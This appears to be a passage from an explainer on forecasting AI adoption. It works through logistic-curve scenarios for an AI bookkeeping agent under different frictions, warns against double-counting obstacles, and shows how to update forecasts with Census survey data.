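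Forecasters can easily set adoption ceilings too low because they think only of the uses they already know. A 1996 advertisement for Cellnet, a British mobile network, presented the mobile phone as a better payphone for people who traveled a lot. Evans estimates that perhaps a quarter of people in rich countries would have wanted one for that purpose. A forecaster who sets a ceiling for AI by counting the jobs that involve writing reports could make the same mistake.

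Finally, the forecaster has to estimate how likely someone is to remove or avoid the obstacle in time. A vendor that loses sales because its product is awkward to install has a strong incentive to fix it, but a professional body that protects its members' fees may prefer to keep its rules as they are.

### A bookkeeping agent in four years

Suppose 5% of accounting firms use an AI bookkeeping agent today, and that comparable software spread at a speed of b = 1 a year. On the logistic curve, with a ceiling of 100%, a is −2.94. After four years a + bt is −2.94 + 4 = 1.06, and

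P(4) = 1 / (1 + e^−1.06) ≈ 74%

Now suppose there is an obstacle, but the forecaster doesn't know which form it will take. A professional body might suspend new sales for a year while it reviews the agent. Use would stay at 5% for that year and then grow as it did previously. Retraining might halve the speed of adoption. Or clients might refuse to let most firms use the agent, which would limit use to 40% of firms. Then today's 5% is an eighth of the ceiling, so a is −1.95.

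The last column gives an imaginary forecaster's probabilities for the four cases. The 30% for no friction is the chance that someone removes or avoids the obstacle before it matters.

| Case | Year 1 | Year 4 | Year 8 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No friction | 13% | 74% | 99% | 30% |
| One-year delay | 5% | 51% | 98% | 30% |
| Half the speed | 8% | 28% | 74% | 25% |
| Ceiling of 40% | 11% | 35% | 40% | 15% |

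The average for year 4 weights each outcome by its probability:

0.30 × 74 + 0.30 × 51 + 0.25 × 28 + 0.15 × 35 ≈ 50%

The friction argument therefore lowers the forecast from 74% to 50%. By year 8 the average is 84%, compared with 99% without friction, and almost all the difference comes from the cases with half the speed or a low ceiling. A forecaster should publish the range as well as the average, since a firm deciding whether to retrain its bookkeepers needs to know that 28% and 74% are both quite possible.

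The forecast also depends on whether people can get around the obstacle. If the chance of no friction is 60% instead of 30%, and the other three cases keep their relative weights, the forecast for year 4 rises from 50% to 60%. These probabilities are judgments, so several people should estimate them separately before comparing answers.

### The same obstacle counted twice

People who list obstacles tend to lower their forecast for each one. Suppose the forecaster assumes a one-year delay for the professional body's review, then halves the speed of adoption because accountants are "cautious." With both adjustments, forecast use after four years is only 19%. But if the accountants are cautious mainly because they are waiting for the review, the one-year delay already accounts for their caution, and the forecast should be 51%. The forecaster can check for this overlap by asking whether the second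 obstacle would still slow adoption if the first were gone.

Even when obstacles are separate, their delays don't always add together. If a firm needs 12 months for legal review and nine months to organize its data, and can do both at once, the delay is 12 months rather than 21.

The comparison technology's adoption speed can also include friction. Firms that bought earlier accounting software had to train staff and get approval, so the speed of b = 1 already reflects that work. The forecaster should adjust it only for differences between the AI agent and that software. An agent that can change a client's records may need more careful approval, which would justify a lower speed, but one that sets itself up may need less training. Recent AI data can include friction in the same way. If law firms' use of AI grew slowly last year because clients forbade uploads, a trend fitted to that year already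 reflects the ban.

### When to change the forecast

Suppose a survey after one year finds that 12% of accounting firms use the bookkeeping agent, with a standard error of two points. That result would be very surprising if friction delayed adoption by a year, because use should still be 5%. It would be fairly surprising if adoption were running at half speed. Bayes' rule multiplies each case's starting probability by the probability of the survey result in that case, then rescales the products to add up to 100%. The probability of no friction rises from 30% to 63%, and the forecast for year 4 rises from 50% to 59%.

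But the probability of the 40% ceiling also rises, from 15% to 30%, because a ceiling hardly affects the first year. Fast early growth is therefore good evidence against a delay but almost none against a ceiling. A forecaster has to look for evidence about a ceiling in the groups that adopted first. In the Census data, AI use in the information and finance sectors didn't change significantly between December 2025 and May 2026, which could be an early sign of a ceiling. However, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that AI use among firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30% in February to about 40% in October. There is little sign yet that large firms have stopped adopting AI.

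Small dips in measured adoption deserve less attention. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of Census data in which use among large firms fell from about 14% to 12%, and adoption seemed to be slowing. Of the roughly 20,000 businesses that answer each survey, only about 440 are large firms, meaning those with at least 250 employees. In a random sample of that size, chance can move a reading of 12% by three points either way. The chart averaged six surveys, which reduces the noise, but a two-point fall was still weak evidence of a lasting decline.

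A change in the survey question is a reason to start a new series, as it was in November 2025. In October 2026 an executive order led the Census Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI," with a note that this was formerly called AI. The first reading with the new wording was 24.2%, down from 24.6%, and the next was 25.0%. The new name doesn't seem to have confused many businesses, but a forecaster shouldn't treat a half-point change across that break as evidence that adoption changed.

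A forecaster learns the most when an obstacle is removed. If the professional body approves the bookkeeping agent and use stays flat for a year, the review was probably not what held firms back, and the forecaster should look for another cause. If use jumps within months, the friction argument was right but no longer applies. If use grows quickly while the obstacle is still there, people have found a way around it, and the forecaster should give that kind of obstacle less weight in other professions where people could do the same.

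A new model's test scores should change the forecast only if it assumed that AI couldn't yet do the work. If clients forbid accountants to upload client files, a better score on a bookkeeping test is no reason to expect faster adoption, unless it is likely to change the clients' minds.
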